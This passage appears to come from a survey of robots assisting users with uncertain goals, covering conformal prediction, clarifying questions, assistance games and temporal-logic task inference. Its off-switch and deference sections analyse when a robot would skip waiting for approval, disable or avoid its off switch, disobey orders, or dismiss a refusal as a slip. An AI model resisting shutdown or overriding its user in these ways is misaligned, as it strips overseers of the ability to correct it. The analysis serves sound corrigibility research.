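Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. With ε = 0.15, q is the 341st score. If that score is 0.70, the set contains every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. At breakfast, with confidences of 0.40 for tea, 0.35 for coffee and 0.25 for juice, the robot would ask the user to choose between tea and coffee. A user who wanted juice would have to stop the robot, which counts as a failure.

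The guarantee is

P(the right option is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε.

The guarantee assumes that the new scenario and the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, the new scenario's score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The right option is in the set if that score is among the lowest 341, which has probability 341/401, or just over 0.85. This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, but the robot then asks more questions. GPT-3.5, one of the models Ren and colleagues tried, was biased towards the last options in the list. With it, the robot still met the target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with their main model.

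The probability is an average over scenarios and over the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. Ren and colleagues made the calibration slightly stricter so that a single calibration set meets the target with 99% probability. For multi-step tasks, they scored each example by its lowest confidence at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence.

The assumption fails if the robot moves to another home or the user's habits change, because the old examples don't represent the new scenarios. A guarantee that the robot will complete the task also requires the person to answer correctly and the arm to carry out the plan. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% without help, but completed the task only 76% of the time. These results come from PaLM-2L, a 2023 language model, and are weak evidence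 of how often a robot with a current model would need to ask.

KnowNo also doesn't account for how serious a failure is. Making the wrong drink counts as much towards the 15% as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The prediction set could leave out a 5% chance of an allergy because it is improbable, yet include two kinds of tea the user would like equally, which would make the robot ask. A lower ε makes the robot safer by making it ask more about everything. KnowNo suits a designer who has to promise a success rate and has no reliable estimate of how serious each failure would be. Where such estimates exist, a value-of-information calculation uses them, unlike conformal prediction.

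### When the robot can't do what the user wants

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends conformal prediction to cases where the robot may be unable to do what the user wants, even after the user has made it clear. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes in words. A second model compares the descriptions with the user's instruction, and "none of the above" is always an option. If the prediction set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the user meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movement, and it learns from the correction.

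The method works better when it starts from the user's possible goals. Suppose the user asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that only compares the movements with the instruction picks the right-hand hole with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list the possible goals with their probabilities, judge the options under each goal, and take the weighted average. Because the user may be left-handed, "none of the above" then gets a substantial probability. This small probability distribution over goals produces better confidences for the calibration.

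They calibrated on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. A real arm then put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. For ambiguous instructions, asking raised the success rate 15 percentage points above that of a similar system without calibration. After the robot also learned from corrections, it succeeded in 85% of trials on the cup task and slightly fewer on the block task. People had to intervene in 6% of steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot requested help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. The differences in success are rough estimates because there were only 20 trials for each kind of instruction.

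### Asking without interrupting too often

During a long task, the robot also has to decide how soon it can ask again. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, address this for a person and a robot who take turns cooking a meal. The person says something vague, such as that they want a sweet, healthy breakfast, and starts to cook. The system, called BALI, uses a language model to list and score dishes that fit the person's words and actions so far. The robot asks a question when

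H > C(t) × log n

where H is the entropy of its belief, n is the number of dishes on the list and C(t) is the cost of interrupting at time t. This cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The largest possible entropy for n dishes is log n, so the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum, is greater than C(t). It picks the question with the largest expected fall in entropy.

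For the three breakfast drinks, this share is 0.98, so the robot would ask unless it had asked very recently. The rule weighs uncertainty against interrupting the user, but it doesn't account for how much a wrong drink would matter. The share would be the same if a mistake hardly mattered.

Ghose and colleagues simulated 967 meals, with an average of 22.7 steps each. BALI identified the right dish at 57.5% of steps without questions and at 75–79% with them, and it asked 1.94 questions per meal. The robot added 4.90 unnecessary steps per meal without questions, 4.10 with questions and a small language model, and 3.12 with questions and a larger one. GOOD, an earlier method that infers goals from dialogue alone, added 13.44. Most of the improvement over GOOD therefore came from parts of the system other than the questions, such as its use of the person's actions.

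The simulated cooks never made mistakes, and there were only three trials with a real robot, all with members of the research group. In one, the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, and learned from the answer that the person was making a salad. The robot took 12–14 seconds to compute each step, a noticeable delay for someone waiting to cook.

### Making the user's next action informative

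A robot can also learn the goal faster without asking the user. In the example of the mug and the pill bottle, only sideways pushes are evidence of the goal. If the joystick has separate modes for forward and sideways movement, the robot will learn more from the user's next push if the joystick is in sideways mode.

Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, built a system that selects a control mode when the user presses a button. It simulates a movement in both directions along each axis and predicts how its belief about the user's goal would change. It favours modes in which one goal would become highly probable and clearly separate from the rest. The robot gives more help once it is more confident about the goal.

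Eight people tried the system with a joystick and with a head array, which has three switches in a headrest. The head array controls one direction at a time, so users have to cycle through seven modes. With the head array, participants pressed significantly fewer buttons when they used the system than when they did all the switching themselves. With the joystick, they used the presses they saved on switching to request the new mode. Tasks took about the same time with or without the system. Participants completed 92.5% of tasks with it and 97.9% without it, but there were only 14 failures in total. They generally preferred the system. It seems most useful for people with the most limited controls, whose inputs give a robot the least information about their goals.

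Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, apply the idea to whole tasks. They call a state a critical decision point if people with different goals would do different things next. To identify these states, they measure how much the probabilities of the person's next actions differ between each pair of goals, add up the differences, and check whether the total is above a threshold.

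Suppose the person could be making a salad or a stew, and most of the shared ingredients are on the table. The robot fetches the rest instead of starting to fill the pan. The person then has to put the kale in either the pan or the bowl, which shows which dish it is. The robot finds such moves by searching up to four steps ahead for actions that suit many dishes and lead the person to make a choice that reveals the dish.

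In simulations with 30 recipes, averaging 18.7 steps, this robot caused 0.70 extra steps per meal. A robot that maximised information gain caused 7.02, because it often took specific actions that were wrong for the dish. A robot that updated its belief but did not try to make the person's actions informative caused 11.0. Fetching ingredients that several dishes share helps even when the robot's best guess is wrong, just as moving the hand straight ahead helps with both the mug and the bottle. The simulated people acted rationally and never changed their minds, and the robot had a full list of the dishes and the ways to make each one. Ghose and colleagues also ran two trials on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook.

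### What asking costs the user

All these methods need an estimate of how much a question burdens the user, and designers often guess. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) measured this burden for a feeding robot that asks for help with unfamiliar food. Fourteen people with mobility limitations, 89 people without them and three occupational therapists simulating limitations took part in an online study of how much work different questions cause. The researchers used their responses to train a model that predicts workload from the type and timing of the questions. Users with mobility limitations had a higher workload, and the robot adjusts its questions to allow for this. If the workload were estimated from able-bodied volunteers, the robot would ask these users too often. Yuan and colleagues count each question as a single step of intervention, because answering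 is easier than taking over the arm. This estimate is probably right for most people, but it could be far too low for someone who speaks with difficulty.

Unreliable answers can greatly reduce the value of a question. Suppose the breakfast robot's speech recognition is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two drinks at random. If the robot uses Bayes' rule to combine what it hears with its belief, its expected cost after the answer is 2.0, so the question is worth 0.5 instead of 2.5. At 75% accuracy, the question is worth less than 0.1, because boiling water without asking is nearly as good as acting on a doubtful answer. For a user with impaired speech, a switch that the robot reads correctly every time may therefore be better than an open question whose answer it often mishears.

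Steering avoids the interruption but has its own drawbacks. The cooking robot learns which dish the person is making by leaving them the step that reveals it, and someone with limited movement may need the most help with that step. The person also may not notice that the robot is steering them. Ghose and colleagues' method works even against someone who is trying to hide their goal. In a game of hide-and-seek, their robot showed itself so that its opponent would flee, then moved out of sight and watched where the opponent went. With a spoken question, the user at least knows what the robot is trying to find out and can decline to answer. Gopinath and Argall's button also leaves the decision to the user, since the robot changes the mode only when the user asks it to.

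## Assistance games and deference to the user

The methods described so far assume that the user ignores the robot's attempts to guess their goal. But a user who knows the robot is guessing can make it easier. In the example of the mug and the pill bottle, a forward push doesn't show which one the user wants, so a user who wants the mug might push left first. A robot that expects this can learn more from each push. Modeling this behavior requires treating the user as a second decision-maker.

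### Two players and one reward

An assistance game is a model in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Later work builds on the definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the state changes after both act, and a reward parameter θ that describes what the human wants. At breakfast, θ would be tea, coffee or juice. The reward for one step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot.

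At the start, chance picks θ from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but the robot can't observe it. They try to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

The robot's fixed aim is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This differs from adopting the human's reward function as its own. A robot that did so after watching someone make coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself.

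Fern and colleagues' model of assistance also has a hidden goal, but it treats the user as part of the robot's environment, following a fixed policy. In an assistance game, the human also chooses a policy and can consider what the robot will learn from it. The reward function doesn't reward teaching or learning directly, but the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because both get more reward when the robot is better informed.

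Games in which two players hold different information are usually far harder to solve than a POMDP. In an assistance game, θ is the only information the human has that the robot lacks, which let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the whole game to a single POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, and the robot needs to remember only its belief. The solution is the best pair of policies, as if the two players had agreed beforehand on what each action would mean. A designer can program the robot to keep to such an agreement but can't ensure that the user will.

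### Why the human has reason to teach

In one example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot expects this behaviour, it infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, their own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The human has given up 0.02, and the robot's work is worth 4.1 more. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and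 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated teaching on a grid with several areas of high reward. In one example with two such areas, a demonstrator who maximised reward went to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who chose a path based on what the robot would infer from it visited both. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the instructive demonstrations. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the human as moderately reliable, because a robot that models the human as perfect can't distinguish reward functions that share the same best path.

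A computer generated these demonstrations, so they show what teaching could achieve rather than how people teach. Still, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to start demonstrating in ways that help the robot learn. The robot may then misinterpret these demonstrations if its likelihood model doesn't account for teaching.

### Learning while helping

A common alternative is to learn the reward function first and optimise it afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as an assistance game with two phases. The human and the robot take turns while the robot learns, and then the robot works alone. Because the robot learns nothing more in the second phase, it should plan with the mean reward.

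Separating learning from acting wastes opportunities. Suppose the user is in the shower and the breakfast robot doesn't know which drink they want. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can either ask through the bathroom door or stand idle. A robot in an assistance game can lay the table, which helps whichever drink the user wants, and ask when the user comes into the kitchen. The question may be unnecessary by then if the user is already reaching for the tea.

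The robot needs no special rule for deciding when to act, ask or wait. If the user's policy is fixed, finding the robot's best policy is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a result that *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020). Laying the table, asking and waiting are all actions in the same planning problem, so the robot can compare them at every step. Some actions require less knowledge of the user's goal than others. In an example *AssistanceZero* gives from the building game Minecraft, digging out a house's foundation takes very little knowledge of the design, while adding the final decorations takes specific knowledge.

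### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also model whether a robot lets its user stop it. A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to prevent a shutdown, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three options. It can take an action worth U to the user without waiting for approval, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the user to either let it proceed or switch it off.

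Five premises lead to the conclusion that the robot should wait:

1. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility and has no other objective.
2. It is uncertain about U and gives some probability to both positive and negative values.
3. The human knows U and switches the robot off exactly when U is negative.
4. Proposing and waiting cost nothing, and the robot does what it proposed.
5. The human's decision is the only further evidence about U that the robot can get.

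If the human lets the robot proceed, the action must be good, and if the human stops it, the action must be bad. Either way, the robot does at least as well as it would by deciding alone. This is another example of the value of information, because the robot learns from the human's decision without having to ask a question.

Suppose an arm is about to clear a pile of papers off the table. This is worth +5 if the user has finished with them and −4 if the user is still sorting them. The robot gives these a probability of 0.6 and 0.4. (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise gives the action a positive value with probability p and a negative one otherwise.)

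| Robot's choice | Result if the papers can go (0.6) | Result if they can't (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear them at once | 5 | −4 | 1.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait; user always decides correctly | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Propose and wait; user decides wrongly 20% of the time | 4 | −0.8 | 2.08 |
| Propose and wait; user decides wrongly half the time | 2.5 | −2 | 0.7 |

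Deferring to a user who always decides correctly raises the average from 1.4 to 3.0. The gain is 1.6 because the robot avoids a loss of 4 in the 40% of cases where the papers should stay (0.4 × 4 = 1.6).

A robot that is certain the action is worth 1.4 gains nothing by waiting, because it expects a well-informed user to let it proceed, which yields the same 1.4. If there is any chance that the user will stop it by mistake, it prefers to act at once. A robot that replaces its belief with the mean behaves the same way.

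A designer can't make a robot safer simply by making it more uncertain. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Users who make mistakes

Premise 3 is the least realistic. If the user decides wrongly with probability e, whether or not the papers can go, waiting is worth

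0.6 × 5 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 4 × e = 3 − 4.6e.

This falls to 1.4, the value of acting immediately, when e is 1.6/4.6, or about 0.35. A robot that expects a higher error rate should clear the papers without waiting.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a user who lets the robot proceed with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × U)), the Boltzmann formula for two options. With the values above, waiting is worthwhile when beta is higher than about 0.135. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

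σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how quickly the user's probability of letting the robot proceed rises with U, the action's worth to the user. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting for the user is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain about U and the user's decision depends strongly on it. If the slope is zero, the robot learns nothing about U from whether the user switches it off.

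Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a toddler alone in a self-driving car as an example of a user who shouldn't have an off switch. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is unaffected. But a robot can observe only button presses. If a tremor often makes a user press the wrong button, e could exceed 0.35 even though the user always knows what they want. The robot would then stop deferring to someone who already has little control over their surroundings. As with questions, a more reliable switch would help.

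Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a user who gives a series of orders that the robot can follow or ignore. They prove that a robot with an accurate model of the user does at least as well by acting on its mean estimate of the reward as by always obeying, and better if the user ever gives a suboptimal order. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the optimal orders. Less reliable users eventually gain more from a robot that sometimes disobeys, though the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

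The proof assumes that the robot's model is right, and Milli and colleagues found that some modeling errors matter much more than others. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the user cared about obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

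Milli and colleagues also found an advantage for the maximum likelihood estimate, a point estimate that picks the reward function that makes the user's orders most probable, ignoring the prior. A robot that uses it obeys a first order whenever any reward function under consideration would make that order the best one. A wrong value of beta doesn't change the robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimated weights. Both properties can fail for the mean reward, which also depends on the prior, because beta determines how much the orders count relative to the prior. A designer who doubts the prior therefore has a reason to prefer the maximum likelihood estimate, at least in the setting they studied, where each order concerns a separate decision and the robot's actions don't affect later ones.

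The proposed remedy for missing features builds on the same estimate. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. If too many of these estimates would have led it to disobey, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying.

### A wrong reward model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that deference based on uncertainty fails when it is most needed, which is when the robot's program contains a mistake. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot knows that it doesn't know θ. But with probability 0.1, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both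 higher than the safe action's value of 1, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice.

In 5% of cases, the robot has the wrong sign and θ is 1, so it causes a loss of 50. Even with the best possible outcomes in the other 95%, the average is about −1. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down. If the program forces the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

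A forced shutdown can also fail if the robot avoids situations in which the human could use the switch. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can make it shut down when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly equals what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the robot is nearly indifferent, so a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to change its behaviour.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that programmers can check thoroughly, whatever errors the rest of the system contains. An assistance game can include such a module. The robot can use its belief to decide when to help, while a separate circuit cuts power to the motors. The check for missing features that Milli and colleagues propose cannot replace this module. Carey describes a robot that mistakes two different orders for the same one. The robot appears to predict every order correctly,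 so it passes the check, and then it carries out the wrong order.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates the stop command from the choice of task. In its version of the game, the robot can block a shutdown, cause one or defer to the human, and the stop command works like an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. This version suits an assistive arm better than the original game does. A user who hits the stop button because their sleeve is caught isn't objecting to clearing the papers, so the robot would be wrong to treat the press as evidence about that task.

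### Deference that fades

Even without a programming error, the robot has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose the arm has watched the user for weeks and is now 99% sure that the papers can go. Acting at once is worth 4.91, and deferring to a user who never errs is worth 4.95. If the user decides wrongly more than 0.8% of the time, the robot should act without waiting. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games.

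Proponents can reply that a good assistant should behave this way. If the belief is accurate, the papers can be cleared away 99 times in 100, and a robot that kept asking would be a nuisance. Users also change their minds, and a robot that allows for this never becomes certain, but that helps only a little. At 98%, the highest belief Jain and Argall's switching rule allowed in the joystick example, the robot should still stop waiting once the user's error rate exceeds 1.6%.

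The reply also depends on the belief being accurate, and the critics wanted deference as a safeguard in case it isn't. The 2022 article illustrates this with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. A kitchen robot that is certain its user wants tea, and uncertain only about which kind, would similarly treat "no tea, thank you" as a slip of the tongue.

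Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in premise 5. If the robot can learn about U in other ways, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The off-switch game gives a robot a good reason to defer while it is still learning, but doesn't guarantee that it will always accept correction.

### What the robot knows and the user doesn't

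Premise 3 also requires the user to know everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and both play optimally. Suppose the arm's camera shows a glass about to slide off the table behind the user. A sudden movement toward it would look like a malfunction, and since most such movements are malfunctions, the user would be right to stop it. If the robot proposed the movement and waited, the glass would fall, so the robot does better to act at once.

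Letting the robot explain itself may not make it defer more often. Garber and colleagues show that better communication never lowers the reward the robot and user can expect, but if the messages have to be short, the robot may defer less often with them than without them.

Users may also not know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a human who is still finding out which of several options they like while a robot helps them choose. Someone trying a feeding robot for the first time may not know how fast they want it to move. Their early choices are partly experiments, and a robot that treats each one as a considered preference could settle on a speed they were only trying out.

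### Ten to the power of 400 houses

Assistance games long remained theoretical because they are hard to solve. Laidlaw and colleagues report that most earlier work used around ten or fewer possible goals, whereas their game has more than 10^400. In it, a human builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid with ten block types, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

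PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. It learns directly from rewards, and early in training nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so the assistant learned to place almost none. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

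AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network estimates the probability of each block type at each position and predicts the human's next action. A search then simulates possible sequences of moves, averaging the reward of each move over the predicted goals and updating the prediction after each simulated human action. The search can therefore account for what the assistant will learn, which planning with a fixed mean can't. Because the score is a sum over blocks, the assistant doesn't need a separate probability for each of the 10^400 houses.

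The assistant also needs a model of the human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. Simulated humans that only tried to maximise reward, including one close to Boltzmann-rational, predicted people's actions poorly. These simulated humans finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. The best model combined imitation of the recordings with planning. Laidlaw and colleagues used this simulated human to compare their assistant with two others. The first continues the human's work when it is confident of the next action, like an autocomplete program. The second starts from the same model and learns to imitate an expert human assistant.

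| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. After it built a wall too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

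These results show that a robot can plan with a belief over an enormous number of goals. They are weaker evidence that it needs the whole belief, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an assistant with the same goal predictor that committed to the most likely house. A misplaced block in Minecraft is also easier to fix than a plate dropped by a robot arm, because a player can remove the block in one action.

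*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for assistance games that the two players repeat many times. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to goals that users revise in conversation.

### Resolving the goal in one step

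Some assistance games have an easy exact solution. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, which extends hindsight optimization to two players, shows this with two block structures. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot each add one more. The wide structure needs both new blocks at the side. The tall structure needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

A robot that assumes the human ignores it expects a human who wants the wide structure to always place a block at the side, and one who wants the tall structure to do so half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the wide structure is b, seeing a block placed at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, that is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall structure. If the human starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the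 tall structure. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants the wide structure can't get it, wherever they place their block.

The proposed robot assumes that the human anticipates this. A human who wants the tall structure does slightly better by starting with a block on top, because a block at the side might occasionally lead the first robot to build the wide one. A block on top therefore signals "tall" and a block at the side signals "wide", and the proposed robot uses this code to build the right structure whatever its prior. The paper proves that this kind of solution is optimal if every goal has its own signalling action and the human loses nothing by signalling. An algorithm can check both conditions about as quickly as it could plan for a known goal.

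The proof also assumes perfectly rational players, but the human's reason to prefer one signal can be so small that real users may not notice it. Suppose people who want the tall structure keep choosing at random between the two placements. With b = 0.2, the robot that relies on the code is wrong 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the robot that assumes the human ignores the code.

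But the 20% are all the people who want the wide structure, and nothing they do can change the result. With the other robot, anyone can get the right structure once they learn the code, which might take only a few tries. For an assistive arm that the same person uses every day, that control could well be worth some early mistakes. The paper's tests were computer simulations, so whether people would learn the code is unknown.

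## Goals with internal structure: ordered tasks and joint plans

Setting a table is a goal with several parts. The dishes and cutlery have to end up in the right places, the dinner plate has to go down before the bowl that stands on it, and the robot should keep its arm away from the candle throughout. The finished table wouldn't show whether the robot got the order right or avoided the candle, so the reward function has to score the whole sequence of events.

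Structure also makes the hypothesis set much larger. With eight objects, there are 256 possible lists of what belongs on the table, and more than 431 million consistent ways to require that some objects go down before others, too many for a designer to write out by hand. Many of these hypotheses predict nearly the same behaviour. A user who puts down a plate and then a bowl may or may not care about the order. The order is clearly free only if the user sometimes puts the bowl down first, which a person with fixed habits may never do.

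### A belief over rules

Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. It starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the bowl is in place". "Eventually" means that a statement becomes true at some point, and "always" means that it is true at every moment. "Until" means that one statement stays true up to the moment another becomes true. A complete rule, called a formula, could require that the arm is always clear of the candle, that the bowl is eventually in place, and that the bowl is not in place until the plate is.

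Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) showed in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* how a robot can infer a probability distribution over formulas from a teacher's demonstrations. Each candidate formula is a list of clauses of these three kinds. If a demonstration satisfies a formula with N clauses, its likelihood under that formula is proportional to 2^N, so each extra clause doubles the likelihood. This is because a teacher who didn't care about the order would probably vary it. After five demonstrations with the plate first, the likelihood of the formula that requires this order is 32 times that of the same formula without the requirement. A demonstration that violates a formula makes that formula much less likely.

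The drawback is that the robot can mistake a habit for a rule. Shah and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations of setting a table. With one of the two priors they tried, the most likely formula given all 71 demonstrations required placing the fork before the spoon. The task didn't require this order, but all but four of the demonstrations happened to follow it.

### Four ways to satisfy a belief

A sequence of actions can satisfy some of the formulas in a belief and break others. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) proposes four criteria for scoring such a sequence. In all four, a formula contributes 1 if the sequence satisfies it and −1 if not.

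- The most likely criterion counts only the formula with the highest probability.
- Maximum coverage adds up the scores for all the formulas and ignores their probabilities.
- Minimum regret adds up the scores for all the formulas, each weighted by its probability.
- The chance-constrained criterion keeps the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of failure the designer accepts. It drops the rest and weights the remaining scores by probability.

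The "most likely" criterion is a point estimate that keeps one formula and discards the rest. The minimum regret criterion is equivalent to using the mean reward, so it is strictly a point estimate too, but every formula contributes to it. Using the mean loses nothing here, because the robot learns nothing more about the formula while it works.

In the paper's main example, the robot can do two things, W1 and W2. There is a 0.7 probability that the task requires only W2, and a 0.3 probability that it requires W1 first and then W2. (Both formulas also forbid a third action.)

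| What the robot does | Score if only W2 matters (0.7) | Score if W1 must come first (0.3) | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2 alone | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| W1, then W2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| W1 alone | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.0 |

Doing W2 alone scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 on the minimum-regret criterion. Doing W1 and then W2 satisfies both formulas and scores 1. The most-likely criterion scores both sequences equally, so a robot using it may well skip W1 and be wrong in 30% of cases, even though doing W1 would have been harmless.

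The criteria differ more sharply when no sequence satisfies every formula. In another example, one formula requires W0 and forbids W2 (probability 0.05), a second requires W1 and forbids W2 (0.15), and a third requires W2 (0.8). Maximum coverage makes the robot do W0 and W1, because this satisfies two of the three formulas, but there is an 80% chance that it is wrong. Minimum regret makes the robot do W2. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert and the robot should satisfy as many experts as possible. It seems a poor choice for a belief inferred from demonstrations, since splitting one hypothesis into two near-copies would double its influence.

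Like confidence thresholds, the four criteria ignore how bad a failure would be. The chance-constrained criterion can be the most dangerous because, with δ = 0.1, it could drop a formula that has a probability of 0.05 even if that formula contains the only warning about the candle.

### Setting the table with 25 formulas

To plan with formulas, the robot must track which parts of each one it has satisfied. In the example with W1 and W2, the stricter formula has four stages of progress and the looser one has three, which makes 12 combinations. Only five of these can occur. For instance, the robot can't satisfy the stricter formula while breaking the looser one. The robot adds this record of progress to its description of the world and learns what to do by ordinary reinforcement learning.

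Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on a table with eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl were stacked, so they had to be placed in a fixed order. They used the most uncertain belief, which was inferred from 30 of the earlier demonstrations. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most likely. They trained one policy with the minimum regret criterion, one with the most likely criterion and two with different values of δ, then ran each policy 20 times on a real arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

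| Criterion | Formulas kept | Stages of progress | Successes on the real arm (of 20) | Violations on the real arm | Successes in simulation (of 20,000) | Violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 20 | 0 | 19,997 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 20 | 0 | 19,995 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 20 | 0 | 19,987 | 13 | 4,882 |
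| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 12 | 8 | 9,920 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The robot that used only the most likely formula set the table incorrectly about half the time, because that formula lacked one of the ordering rules. The other robots almost never made a mistake. All the robots started from the same belief and differed only in how much of it they used, whereas the two robots in Javdani and colleagues' grasping experiment also differed in when they began to help. This experiment is therefore a cleaner test of whether a robot should keep more than one hypothesis.

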